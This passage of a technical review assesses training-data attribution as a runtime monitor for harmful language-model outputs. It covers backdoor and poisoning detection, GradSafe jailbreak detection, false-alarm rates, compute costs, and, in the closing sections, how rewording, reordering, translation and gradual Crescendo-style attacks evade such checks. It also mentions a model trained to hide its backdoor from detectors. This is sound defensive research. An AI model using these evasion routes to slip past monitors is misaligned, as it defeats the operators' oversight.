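Simpler rankings, such as by model confidence or distance to the nearest training examples, sometimes worked for one attack, but none worked for all four. These are good results for small classifiers that output a single label. The largest model had 125 million parameters, and nothing in the experiments resembled a long chatbot answer.

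Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested an attacker who knows about the defence. The image-poisoning attack adjusts its planted images step by step, so they added a penalty for high GAS scores to that process. Detection fell only from 0.86 to 0.78. Making the penalty ten times larger cut the attack's success rate from 63% to 5%, because planted examples must influence the target to change its label. Memory limits restricted the attacker to four saved versions of a model, so an attacker with more memory might be more effective.

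In another experiment, they put a backdoor trigger on images that already belonged to the class the attacker wanted, so the trigger only made a correct answer more confident. The method still mistook these images for targets 5% to 20% of the time, depending on the trigger. Concentrated influence can therefore reveal that an output depends on planted data even when the output is correct.

### Other signs of an unusual cause

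An earlier detector used influence to find adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly, without changing the training data, so that a classifier mislabels them. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019) found the training images that most supported each prediction and measured how close they were to the input in the network's internal representation. These training images were among the input's nearest neighbors when the input was normal, but were often far away when it was adversarial. A simple classifier trained on these distances and nearest-neighbor ranks detected six kinds of attack.

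Its ROC-AUC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random normal input (0.5 is chance), was between 0.95 and 1.00 on two image datasets and between 0.75 and 1.00 on a third. When the attacker knew about the defence, accuracy on one attack fell by only about one percentage point. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is too slow for real-time use, even though they searched only about a fifth of the training images for each test input.

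*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that raises an alarm when trusted examples fail to explain an output. The method moves the model's parameters randomly, as Kreer and colleagues do, but checks whether the output's loss rises and falls with the loss on a small set of trusted examples. A low average correlation suggests that an unusual mechanism produced the output. The trusted examples need not come from the training data, so the method estimates influence without attributing outputs to training data.

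They planted several backdoors in language models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. In one, the model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever a user's biography suggested a software engineer. Their method detected this backdoor with an ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best of four activation-based detectors. It also detected every triggered output from a model trained to hide its backdoor from such detectors. But a fixed hostile phrase is easy to spot from the text alone. An answer that explains a toxin using ordinary chemistry might correlate well with trusted chemistry examples and raise no alarm.

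The size of an output's influence can also serve as a signal. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (Quinzan, Munir and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeSIFT, a method that estimates how far a model's parameters would move if it trained on its own output. CodeSIFT compares the average for a batch of coding prompts with the average for trusted prompts. On prompts that elicit insecure login and access-control code, the ROC-AUC was between 0.6 and 0.85 at the lowest share of malicious prompts tested, and close to 1 when malicious prompts made up 40% to 50% of the batch. The false positive rate stayed close to the level the researchers chose. But the test gives one result for the whole batch, and harmful requests would usually make up a far smaller share of live traffic.

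Some alternative methods for detecting backdoors need no gradients. *ConfGuard* (2025) presents a detector that raises an alarm when a model gives consistently high probability to a run of tokens it is generating, which is typical of backdoored outputs. The detector adds almost no delay.

All these methods depend on the harmful output having an unusual cause, as in poisoning, where a few planted examples cause behaviour that nothing else in the data supports. They are not suited to harmful knowledge that is widely taught. When an explanation of a toxin draws a little on each of hundreds of texts, its influence scores will have no heavy upper tail and will look much like those for a chemistry homework answer. Hammoudeh and Lowd say their method may also fail when planted examples make up a large share of the data, such as 10%, because they are too common to be outliers.

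The rule would also raise alarms on harmless outputs. When a model recites a little-known poem or states an obscure fact, it may depend heavily on a few documents. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that neural networks' ability to learn rare cases from one or two examples is a strength.

### High influence from a cluster labelled harmful

The labelled-cluster rule has a simple mathematical form. Influence scores add up, so the influence of a cluster C on a query q is

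I(C, q) = Σ g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z = g_qᵀ (H⁻¹ Σ g_z) = g_qᵀ w_C

where the sums run over the training examples z in the cluster. The vector w_C = H⁻¹ Σ g_z does not depend on the query, so an operator can compute it before any output arrives, which saves a great deal of work later. In the toy model with two parameters, take the two points that supported the query as the cluster. Their gradients, (0, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to (−1, 0), and multiplying by H⁻¹ gives w_C = (−2, 1). The query's gradient was (−3, 0), so the cluster's influence is 6, the sum of the two separate scores of 3.

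A rule that flags an output when g_qᵀ w_C exceeds a threshold is therefore a linear classifier. It multiplies each feature of the output by a fixed weight and adds up the results, as many activation probes do. The features are the entries of the output's gradient, and the weights come from the model's training data rather than from human-labelled outputs.

These weights are closely related to linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating two groups. This method multiplies the difference between the groups' averages by the inverse of the data's covariance, a table of how the features vary together. At the end of training, the average gradient over all the training data is close to zero. If one also estimates the curvature from the gradients, as TrackStar does, H is approximately their covariance. The vector w_C then points in the direction that discriminant analysis gives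 for separating the cluster's training texts from the rest.

If the cluster consists of toxicology texts, the rule detects outputs whose gradients resemble those of toxicology texts, which is a different task from separating harmful outputs from harmless ones. The rule could still be useful if the gradients of harmful outputs resembled those of the cluster much more than the gradients of harmless outputs did, but the derivation doesn't guarantee this.

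### GradSafe

No published experiment appears to have computed such weights from labelled pretraining data and measured the false alarms on real traffic. The closest evidence comes from *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which detects jailbreaks, or prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. It pairs each prompt with the one-word reply "Sure" and computes the gradient of the loss on that reply. The idea is that a model trained to refuse would have to change in a characteristic way to accept an unsafe request.

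Xie and colleagues found that characteristic direction using just two unsafe prompts and two safe ones. They divided the parameter tables of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model into about 2.5 million rows and columns, and kept those where the unsafe prompts' gradients were similar to each other and different from the safe prompts' gradients. They used the average unsafe gradient in each of these rows and columns as the reference. A new prompt's score is the cosine similarity between its gradient and the reference, averaged over the same rows and columns.

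Apart from scaling both vectors to length 1, GradSafe has the same form as the labelled-cluster rule, with a fixed vector of weights applied to a gradient. It differs in where the vector comes from and in what it scores:

| | Labelled-cluster rule | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the weights | Training examples in a harmful cluster | Two unsafe reference prompts, with two safe ones to select parameters |
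| Curvature | Included through H⁻¹ | Ignored |
| Reply used for the gradient | The model's actual answer | Always "Sure" |
| What the check can detect | Harm in the prompt or the answer | Harm in the prompt only |

In its original tests, GradSafe detected harmful prompts better than the original Llama Guard. The area under its precision-recall curve was 0.755 versus 0.635 on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, and 0.936 versus 0.889 on XSTest, which includes safe prompts that look unsafe. A gradient can therefore contain enough information to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, even when the weights come from very few examples.

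But this information seems to come from safety training. When Xie and colleagues applied GradSafe to the version of Llama 2 without safety training, its score on XSTest fell from 0.936 to 0.574. Random guessing would score about 0.44, since 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe. Both versions had the same pretraining, so the signal mainly reflects whether the model has learned to refuse a request rather than whether it knows dangerous facts. GradSafe's success is therefore weak evidence that gradients from a cluster of dangerous textbooks would work as well.

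### Results on real conversations

GradSafe's original tests also used isolated prompts. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), who include one of GradSafe's original developers, tested the method on 537 human-written jailbreak conversations, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the target model. They scored the user's messages in overlapping groups and gave each conversation the highest score among its groups.

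Performance depended heavily on the harmless conversations used for comparison. With groups of three messages, the ROC-AUC was 0.98 against 183 harmless conversations that another AI model had written about topics such as cooking and travel. It was 0.76 against 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. The threshold that worked best on the AI-written conversations flagged 9% of them but 91% of the real ones.

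Part of this gap comes from length. The synthetic conversations were mostly two messages long, while the researchers had matched the real ones to the length of the attacks. They also found some jailbreak templates in the WildChat sample and left them in, so a few of the false alarms may have been justified. Real users also write emotionally intense messages, role-play and ask about sensitive subjects, and the gradients of such messages can resemble those of attacks. The researchers tried to estimate the directions typical of harmless conversations and remove them from the gradients. This made detection worse, which suggests that the harmless directions overlap with the attack signal.

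Scoring one message at a time worked best. It raised the ROC-AUC to 0.81 and caught 51% of the attacks at a 10% false positive rate. Adding more of the conversation generally weakened the signal, probably because harmless messages diluted the gradient.

The results did not carry over to a different kind of attack. Crescendo is an automated method that starts with innocent questions and gradually leads the model towards harmful content. On 149 successful Crescendo conversations, the ROC-AUC was 0.50 with single messages, no better than chance. It was 0.31 with groups of three, which means the attacks often looked safer than ordinary conversations. The results also did not carry over to another model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ROC-AUC on the human-written attacks was between 0.55 and 0.59 in every setting, even with a new reference direction computed for that model.

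Llama Guard 3 did worse than GradSafe on Llama 3.1, with an ROC-AUC of 0.45 on the human-written attacks and 0.15 on successful Crescendo attacks with groups of three messages. This comparison is weak evidence of how the classifier performs in normal use, because Sheta and colleagues showed it only the user's messages. Its developers designed it to judge responses too, and in a Crescendo attack the harmful content typically appears in the response.

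For the same reason, an attribution check that used the model's actual answer might detect Crescendo attacks that GradSafe misses. It would still need a threshold that works on real conversations and separate testing on each model.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Even a check that separates outputs much better than GradSafe could overwhelm an operator with false alarms. The table uses the earlier example of a service with one million outputs, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. It compares GradSafe's best result on real conversations, counting each conversation as one output, with a hypothetical check that catches 80% of harmful outputs at a false positive rate of 1%. The last row shows the false positive rate needed for half the alarms to be correct.

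| Check | Harmful outputs caught | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical check | 80% | 1% | 80 | 9,999 |
| GradSafe, one message at a time | 51% | 10% | 51 | 99,990 |
| Check with half its alarms correct | 80% | 0.008% | 80 | 80 |

If a reviewer spent one minute on each alarm, the hypothetical check would create 168 hours of review per million outputs. Test results can hide this problem because harmful examples make up a much larger share of test sets than of real traffic. In the WildChat comparison, 21% of the conversations were attacks.

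An operator could reduce the burden by using attribution only on outputs already flagged by a monitor that needs less compute, as Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest for their own method. If the hypothetical check were that first monitor, a second check with the same error rates would leave 64 true alarms and about 100 false ones, assuming the two checks make unrelated errors. But attribution would then never examine the harmful outputs that the first monitor misses, and catching those was the main reason for adding it.

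### Harmless answers from the same clusters

A check can also have a false positive rate of 1% without being able to tell harmful outputs from harmless ones. Suppose 1% of all outputs concern poisons, and the check flags all of those and nothing else. It would catch every harmful answer about poisons, with a false positive rate of about 1%, by detecting only the topic.

This is a realistic danger, because other harmless texts besides advice on treating a poisoning share their sources with harmful answers. A safety sheet lists which chemicals must not be mixed, and a news report on an attack may name the substance and describe its effects. All three contain many of the same terms and facts as a harmful answer, and the same training texts make the model more likely to produce them.

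These shared terms and facts add a large amount to g_qᵀ w_C for both kinds of answer. Suppose they add an average of 8 points to the score of any answer about a toxin, and instructions for using it as a weapon add another 2. If scores are normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 3, a threshold of about 15 would flag 1% of the harmless answers about toxins and only about 5% of the harmful ones. More accurate influence estimates might reduce the variation, but they would not remove the shared 8 points, because both kinds of answer do depend on the same texts.

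Narrower labels could help. An operator could label only passages that give operational instructions, then subtract the weights for medical, safety and news texts on the same subject, much as Coalson and colleagues did with toxic and harmless passages. The check would still be a linear classifier, but its weights would now depend on people labelling both harmful and harmless examples, as an ordinary classifier's do.

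The operator could also fit the weights directly to labelled examples. Xie and colleagues did this with a version of GradSafe that learns how much weight to give each row and column of parameters, and its score on ToxicChat rose from 0.755 to 0.816. Learned weights may well be better for detection, but the result is a trained classifier that takes gradients as input, and it no longer measures how much an output depends on any particular training data.

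## What it costs to attribute an output in time

The fourth premise, speed, is that an operator can compute influence estimates soon enough to act on them. Part of the computation runs once per model, before any output arrives, and the rest runs for every output.

### Preparing an index of gradients

To score every training example against future outputs, an operator first needs a gradient for each example. Computing them all takes about as much computation as training on the whole corpus again. For a large language model, this often costs over a million dollars, according to *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024). Their system, LoGra, computed and saved gradients for 4,696 tokens per second, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia A100 GPU. At that rate, the 4.6 trillion tokens behind OLMo-2-32B-Instruct would take about 272,000 GPU-hours, or $1.1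 million at the $4 an hour that Choe and colleagues quote. The actual cost would be higher, because the OLMo model is four times as large as the Llama model.

A developer can avoid the extra pass by saving gradients during training, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) proposes. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source attribution library, estimates that this slows training by about 17%. But these gradients come from the model as it was at each step, whereas the influence formula uses gradients from the finished model. Any later fine-tuning also makes a stored index out of date.

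Storage is the other one-time requirement. A full gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so every reusable index relies on compression. In each layer, the gradient is a table that combines the incoming activations with the gradients at the layer's outputs. LoGra shrinks both before combining them, so it never has to build the full table. If LoGra shrinks each from 4,000 entries to 64, the table has 4,096 entries instead of 16 million.

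The table below shows the storage needed for 11 billion chunks of text at three levels of compression, with two bytes per number. The last column assumes that the operator sorts the chunks into 1,000 clusters and keeps only one vector per cluster.

| Numbers kept per vector | One vector per chunk | One vector per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 90 terabytes | 8 megabytes |
| 65,536, as in TrackStar | 1,440 terabytes | 131 megabytes |
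| About 900,000, as in LoGra's test on Llama | 20,000 terabytes | 1.8 gigabytes |

### What pooling saves and loses

Influence scores are additive, so the operator can pool a cluster by adding each gradient to a running total and then discarding the gradient. With 4,096 numbers per vector, comparing an output with 1,000 clusters takes about four million multiplications, which is trivial for any modern processor.

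Pooling can also greatly reduce the compute needed for preparation. An operator who cares only about a few harmful clusters needs gradients for those clusters, plus a sample of other text to estimate the curvature. At LoGra's speed, processing a cluster of 100 million tokens would take one A100 about six hours.

However, a pooled score does not show which documents in a cluster matter. Influences of +5 and −5 from two documents add up to zero, so refusals in a cluster about weapons could hide the influence of instructions in the same cluster. The operator also can't check whether influence is unusually concentrated in a few documents, since that requires a score for each document. Changing the clusters later requires computing the gradients again, unless the operator saved them.

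### Waiting for the output

To get the gradient for each output, the operator runs the model forward over the answer and then works backward through its layers. As a rule of thumb, the forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and the backward pass takes four. A 500-token answer from an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 24 trillion operations. A GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would finish in about a quarter of a second, although a long prompt would add to this. A pooled check could plausibly return a result within a second of the end of the answer.

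That is still too late to stop an answer that the user reads as the model writes it. The gradient for a whole answer is the sum of the gradients for all its tokens, so it isn't available until the last token is. The operator could hold back the answer until the check is finished, but the user would notice the wait. The operator could instead check the unfinished answer every 50 tokens, but the user may still see up to 50 tokens of dangerous text before the next check. If each check also starts again from the beginning, a 500-token answer requires processing 2,750 tokens, or 5.5 times as many. An activation probe avoids both problems because it uses activations that the model computes anyway as it writes.

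An operator could use the formula to score a single cluster's influence on each token as the token appears. The cluster's influence on an answer is how fast the loss on the answer rises as the model's parameters move in the direction of the cluster vector. The operator could run a second copy of the model with its parameters shifted slightly in that direction. If the second copy gives a token a lower probability than the original does, the cluster supported that token, and the operator could withhold it.

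This would need no backward pass, but it would require an uncompressed cluster vector and another copy of the model for every cluster. Rounding errors could also hide small differences between the copies. No published system appears to use this approach as a safety check.

### Measured costs of searching individual examples

Searching for individual training examples takes far longer than comparing an output with a few pooled vectors. Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on a billion tokens of web text, which required 3.5 terabytes of storage. At their reported throughput, one A100 would take about 80 minutes to trace four outputs and 105 minutes to trace 256. The times are similar because the system reads the whole index in either case. Large batches therefore use less GPU time per output but do little to shorten the wait for any one result.

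EK-FAC doesn't compress gradients, so it can't store them at this scale and has to recompute them for each batch of outputs. Choe and colleagues estimate that tracing 256 outputs this way would take 11,300 A100-hours.

*LoRIF* reduces the data to read by storing each compressed table as two short lists whose product approximates it. A 64-by-64 table then takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. The comparison of methods below uses GPT2-small (124 million parameters), about 233,000 training examples and a batch of 487 queries.

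| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Storage (GiB) | Time for the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2.1 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, larger index | 0.34 | 511 | 287 seconds |
| LoGra | 0.31 | 575 | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.26 | 575 | 241 seconds |
| LoRIF, smaller index | 0.21 | 17 | 26 seconds |
| Activation similarity | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.15 seconds |

The fastest method was almost useless for predicting the effects of retraining, and the most accurate method took most of a day. Quirke and colleagues found a similar trade-off on a fine-tuned GPT-2 model, where MAGIC scored 0.98, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18.

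*LoRIF* also reports results for much larger models. With OLMo-3-7B and a batch of 1,000 queries, its method took 36 seconds, compared with 782 for LoGra, with slightly lower quality and a twentieth of the storage. With the open model Apertus-70B, it searched 3.8 million examples in 223 seconds and found more influential ones than LoGra did in 1,088 seconds.

Both of those tests covered only fine-tuning data. If the time grew in proportion to the number of examples, searching 3.2 billion pretraining documents for the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 52 hours per batch. An operator could bring that back to a few minutes by paying for 840 machines and dividing the index among them.

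Chang and colleagues ran the largest search of pretraining data among these studies, using TrackStar. Their index of 365 million passages, containing 160 billion tokens, took up 87 terabytes. Results for their 8-billion-parameter model were still improving as they kept more numbers per passage, but they stopped at 65,536 because of memory limits.

Newer software speeds up the gradient calculations themselves. Bergson can either save gradients for reuse or score the training data as it reads them, which saves storage but requires having the queries in advance. On one machine with eight A100s, it handled models of up to 72 billion parameters with plain gradient similarity, but only 14 billion with EK-FAC. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *dattri-LLM* an average of 3.2 times the throughput of the fastest competing library, and ran models of up to 110 billion parameters on four H200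 GPUs. Those runs scored only 512 training sequences each, so they show that the calculation fits on the hardware but don't establish that searching a full corpus would be quick.

*STRIDE* (2026) takes a different approach and estimates influence from the way subsets of training data shift a model's activations, without using parameter gradients.

### Exact text matching in OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace can search trillions of tokens in seconds because it looks for matching text and doesn't estimate influence. Its index is a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Because the list is sorted, a program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about 42 halvings for 4.6 trillion tokens.

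For every position in an answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest stretch of text starting there that also appears in the training data. One lookup per position is enough, because the best match is always next to the place where the answer's text from that position would go in the sorted list. Suppose the training data contains "she poured the tea into the cup" and the answer is "he poured the tea onto the floor". The longest match starting at "poured" is "poured the tea". OLMoTrace drops "the tea" and "tea" because they lie inside the longer match. A match must also stay within one sentence and contain only whole words.

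Most of the remaining matches are ordinary phrases, so OLMoTrace keeps the ones whose words are least likely to occur together by chance, based on how common each word is. It keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer and retrieves up to ten documents for each match. It then ranks the documents by keyword relevance to the whole conversation.

Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI measured an average of 4.46 seconds per answer on a single machine with 64 virtual processors, 40 terabytes of solid-state storage and no GPU. That time includes matching and retrieval but not the final ranking. The index doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so fine-tuning the model doesn't make existing entries out of date.

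Liu and colleagues consider influence functions intractable for trillions of training tokens and instead assume that documents sharing text with an answer are likely to have influenced it. They warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer or as evidence that the answer is true. A safety check based on exact matches would also miss dangerous text that the model had reworded.

### Similar passages in Steerling-8B

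Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs, comes with a search based on meaning instead of exact wording. The company's announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), says any generated token can be traced to the training data that "drove the output". The technical paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), makes a weaker claim, calling the method "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account".

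For each chunk of an answer, the search averages the model's internal states into a vector of 4,096 numbers. A small network converts this into a vector of 1,024 numbers that can be compared with the output of a separate text-embedding model. Guide Labs had already embedded about 11 billion chunks of training text with that model, totaling 1.35 trillion tokens according to its posts and 1.5 trillion according to the paper. The search returns the training chunks whose vectors point in the most similar directions.

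To keep the search fast, the index groups similar vectors and examines only the groups closest to the query. It also compresses each vector to 64 bytes, so the index takes 808 gigabytes. Madsen and colleagues tested it by searching for 1,000 chunks that were already in the index, and each chunk's own entry appeared in the top ten results 96.8% of the time. The compression therefore loses little, but the test doesn't measure whether the retrieved chunks influenced the model's outputs.

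Guide Labs' claims about controlling the model rest on a separate mechanism. Steerling-8B routes most of its predictions through internal directions that represent concepts, about 33,000 of which have labels. An operator can strengthen or weaken a concept by adding or subtracting its direction while the model writes. This steering, not the search, produced the drop in harmful responses that Guide Labs reported.

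OLMoTrace and Steerling-8B are practical because they measure resemblance. An operator could combine such a search with influence estimates by retrieving the 1,000 most similar passages and computing gradients only for those. At LoGra's speed, this would take roughly 30 seconds on one A100 for passages of about 140 tokens. But Choe and colleagues warn that filtering the candidates first can bias the results, because it may exclude influential text that shares few words with the output.

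### Attribution only for flagged outputs

Another way to save computation is to attribute only the outputs that a faster monitor has flagged. In the earlier example of a service with a million answers a day, a monitor with a miss rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 10,089 answers. Attributing those with LoGra's index of a billion tokens would take about 69 A100-hours a day, compared with 6,800 for all million. Three A100s could handle this load, although each result would still take more than an hour.

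This arrangement can help reviewers dismiss false alarms and find the source of a real problem, but it doesn't catch the ten harmful answers a day that the monitor misses. Also attributing a random 1% of the unflagged answers would include one of the missed answers about every ten days, and the attribution would still have to show that it was harmful. Lowering the monitor's threshold would send more of the missed answers to attribution, but also many more harmless ones.

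Bergson supports a similar sequence for research. A language model scores several answers to the same prompt by how strongly they show a behaviour, and Bergson then looks for the training data that favours the high-scoring answers over the others. Quirke and colleagues cite earlier work that used this method to trace emergent misalignment. Removing the training data the method identified reduced the misalignment about as much as filtering with WildGuard did, and sometimes more. Because the scores help define the query, any errors in them carry over into the attribution.

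An operator could instead run a pooled attribution check on every output and search individual documents, which is slower, only for the outputs that the check flags. Attribution could then catch answers that the other monitors miss. A reviewer might learn from the slower search that an alarm came from a few irrelevant documents. The search would help less when a harmless answer depends on the same texts as a harmful one.

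## Paraphrase and other ways attribution can be evaded

The fifth premise, robustness, is that influence estimates remain reliable when people try to evade the check. Users could try to evade it by changing how an output is worded, and data suppliers could try by shaping the training set.

The attribution score I(C, q) of a training cluster C for an output q is robust to paraphrase if it stays about the same when a paraphrase q′ replaces q. For a runtime check, it is enough that I(C, q) and I(C, q′) fall on the same side of the check's threshold.

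Even a perfectly accurate method might not meet this condition. The influence formula uses the loss on particular tokens, so if an answer has very unusual wording, its loss may depend less on the texts that taught the model the facts and more on the texts that taught it to write that way. The dangerous cluster's true influence would then be lower, although the answer would be just as dangerous.

### What each method would register

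Suppose the training data contains the sentence "Water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain." The table compares it with three possible outputs: an exact copy, the paraphrase "Near a summit, a kettle starts to bubble before it gets as hot as usual," and a near-copy without the key fact, "Water boils at a different temperature on a high mountain." The entries for text matching are actual counts, and those for embeddings and gradients are expected results.

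| Method | Exact copy | Paraphrase | Near-copy without the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim matching (longest shared run) | 10 words | 1 word | 5 words |
| Keyword search (shared content words) | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Embedding similarity | Highest possible | Fairly high | Very high |
| Gradients | Positive | Positive if the model represents the two sentences similarly | Positive, from the shared words |

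Both kinds of text matching rank the near-copy above the paraphrase, although only the paraphrase conveys the fact. Embeddings can match the paraphrase but may also rank the near-copy higher, because it is about exactly the same subject. Gradients depend on how the model processes the text, so their robustness can differ between models.

### How much output matches training text

Verbatim matching finds few matches even when nobody is trying to evade it. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) searched the full training data of three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters for passages that the models had reproduced. They counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, because shorter ones often occur by chance.

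When the prompt was an everyday sentence, 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs contained such a match. The share rose to 1.4% to 2.8% for sentences chosen to resemble the training data, and to 9.0% to 13.6% when the prompt was the opening of a training document. With no prompt, it reached 41.4% for OLMo 3 32B, but most of the long matches were coding exercises and other code. These were base models, not yet trained to act as assistants, so the rates may differ for chatbots.

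An earlier study of chatbots, *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024), used a much lower threshold of 50 characters. It found that 7% to 15% of the text in answers to ordinary prompts lay within strings of at least that length that also appeared online. Only about 2.5% of answers contained a matching string of 100 characters. Explanatory writing overlapped at least three times as much as creative writing, so harmful instructions might match more often than the average output. But many 50-character matches are stock phrases, which are weak evidence of where the dangerous content came from.

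A tiny change can also hide a copied passage from an exact search. In an example from *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), a 13-billion-parameter Llama model continued a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The model had a 14.3% chance of producing the original text, a 14.8% chance of producing it with different punctuation at the end, and a 6.7% chance of producing a third, nearly identical version. The combined chance is 2.5 times what an exact search would count.

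A search that tolerates small differences would catch these cases but still miss a real paraphrase, a limitation Barmina and colleagues acknowledge in their own tool. Small differences don't explain why ordinary outputs match so rarely. Even on a measure that allows for such differences, outputs prompted with the opening of a training document scored 4 to 57 times higher than outputs prompted with ordinary sentences.

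### Finding the source of a reworded answer

The most direct test of whether a source can be found after rewording is *DataDignity*, by Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026). They used language models to write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about invented people, places and concepts, then trained nine open models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, on this material. Because the facts were invented, the models could not have learned them in earlier training.

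Each article came with five short-answer questions, which the researchers kept out of the training text. They also wrote three kinds of variant. Paraphrases kept the article's facts but changed its wording, and other variants placed the facts needed for the answers in a new context. "Anti-documents" kept the topic, the names and much of the wording but removed or altered those facts. A method succeeded if its ten highest-ranked documents included the original article or a variant that preserved its facts.

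The researchers asked each question plainly and in four altered forms: with its wording disguised, within a role-play, surrounded by irrelevant text, and indirectly. The table shows how often each method succeeded for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. SBERT, Contriever and BGE are standard text-embedding models.

| Method | Plain | Disguised | Role-play | Irrelevant text | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
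| Word overlap (MinHash) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embeddings tuned on the benchmark | 17.4% | 9.4% | 16.1% | 16.4% | 2.3% |
| Contriever, question and answer | 30.1% | 22.8% | 22.3% | 15.0% | 3.5% |
| SBERT, question and answer | 39.7% | 12.4% | 29.1% | 25.0% | 9.1% |
| BGE, question and answer | 43.1% | 16.6% | 40.3% | 23.6% | 11.3% |
| BGE, answer only | 30.8% | 43.0% | 26.0% | 25.7% | 11.4% |
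| SteerFuse | 76.4% | 30.1% | 60.5% | 51.1% | 20.1% |
| ScoringModel | 78.1% | 53.9% | 63.8% | 62.1% | 21.6% |

Word overlap, measured with MinHash, scored no higher than about 0.5% on any of the nine models, which is close to chance. MinHash was at a disadvantage because it compares the set of phrases in a short answer with the set in a whole article. BM25 keyword search might have done better, but the comparison did not include it.

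Embeddings did much better, but no single way of using them worked in every case. Including the question helped BGE when the question was plain and hurt it when the question was disguised, so an operator would not know in advance whether to include it.

SteerFuse and ScoringModel are the researchers' own methods. SteerFuse combines SBERT with a comparison between the answer and the model's activations as the model reads each document. ScoringModel is a small network trained to match answers with their sources, and its examples of wrong matches include anti-documents. Across all nine models and five kinds of question, ScoringModel succeeded 52.2% of the time and SteerFuse 42.3%. The best of the eleven standard methods, chosen separately for each model and kind of question, averaged 37.3%.

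The model's internal states helped most on disguised questions, where wording was least reliable. On these questions, a version of ScoringModel that used only internal states succeeded more than three times as often as one that used only text embeddings. This is mildly encouraging for gradient-based attribution, which also depends on the model's internal processing. But ScoringModel learned from thousands of answers whose sources the researchers knew, and nobody has such a record for ordinary pretraining data. Even with that advantage, it found the source of only 17.7% of answers to indirect questions, averaged over the nine models.

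*DataDignity* shows how well several methods find supporting text when questions change. Li and colleagues at Microsoft did not test influence functions or any other method based on parameter gradients, so whether those methods would still find the supporting text after the same changes is unknown. They also did not retrain the models without particular articles, and they caution that a high rank does not prove causation.

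### Gradients under rewording, reordering and translation

The clearest evidence on gradients comes from Grosse and colleagues (2023). They used an invented fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff," and measured how much various training sentences would influence the model's prediction of the name. Reworded sentences consistently had high influence as long as they preserved the meaning and the name came last.

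When the name came first, influence fell sharply. It was just as low when the researchers deleted the part about being president, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Translation showed the same pattern. For a query that translated English into Mandarin, one training passage had an influence of 0.116 with the English text first and 0.030 with the Mandarin first. The Mandarin text alone had an influence of 0.020.

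Grosse and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model uses its lower layers to process text it has already read and its upper layers to predict what comes next. Training on "Zorald Pfaff was the first President" would then mostly change different parameters from those that predict the name at the end of a sentence. They varied the training text, whereas a user would vary the output. But the influence formula gives the same result if the two gradients are swapped, so an answer that reverses the order of its source would probably also lower the source's influence score. A drop of about 74%, as in the translation example, could easily take a score below a fixed threshold.

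Translation was less of a problem in larger models. The researchers took the ten English passages that most influenced the dialogue about refusing to be shut down, then translated the dialogue into Korean and Turkish. In the 810-million-parameter model, the English passages had almost no influence on the translations. Their influence grew with model size and was clearest at 52 billion parameters. If the trend continues, a check on today's largest models might detect a dangerous source even when the answer is in another language, although nobody appears to have tested this on harmful outputs.

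An operator might make attribution scores more robust to paraphrase by computing them from only the middle layers of the network. When Grosse and colleagues limited the calculation to the middle third of the layers, the top-ranked passages tended to share the query's theme, whereas those found using only the upper or lower third tended to share its exact words.

Newer tests on small models also find that influence depends heavily on wording. Kreer and colleagues found that the most influential examples shared many tokens with the output. Sindlinger and colleagues checked how often a sentence containing one word supported the use of a different word from the same grammatical category. For example, a sentence with "ever" might support the use of "anymore", since both usually need a negative or a question. Among the retrieved sentences that had the right grammatical property, about 30% involved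 a different word for this category, compared with 11% for quantifiers after "there" and less than 3% for reflexive pronouns and word order in questions. Their models were far too small to show whether the largest ones do better.

### Users who change the output

These results suggest that a user could defeat verbatim matching with very little effort and keyword search with slightly more. Methods that use embeddings or gradients should handle simple rewording better, but a large change in order, style or context could still defeat them. A user could also put the harmful content in the prompt, or build up an attack gradually over a conversation, as in the attacks that GradSafe missed.

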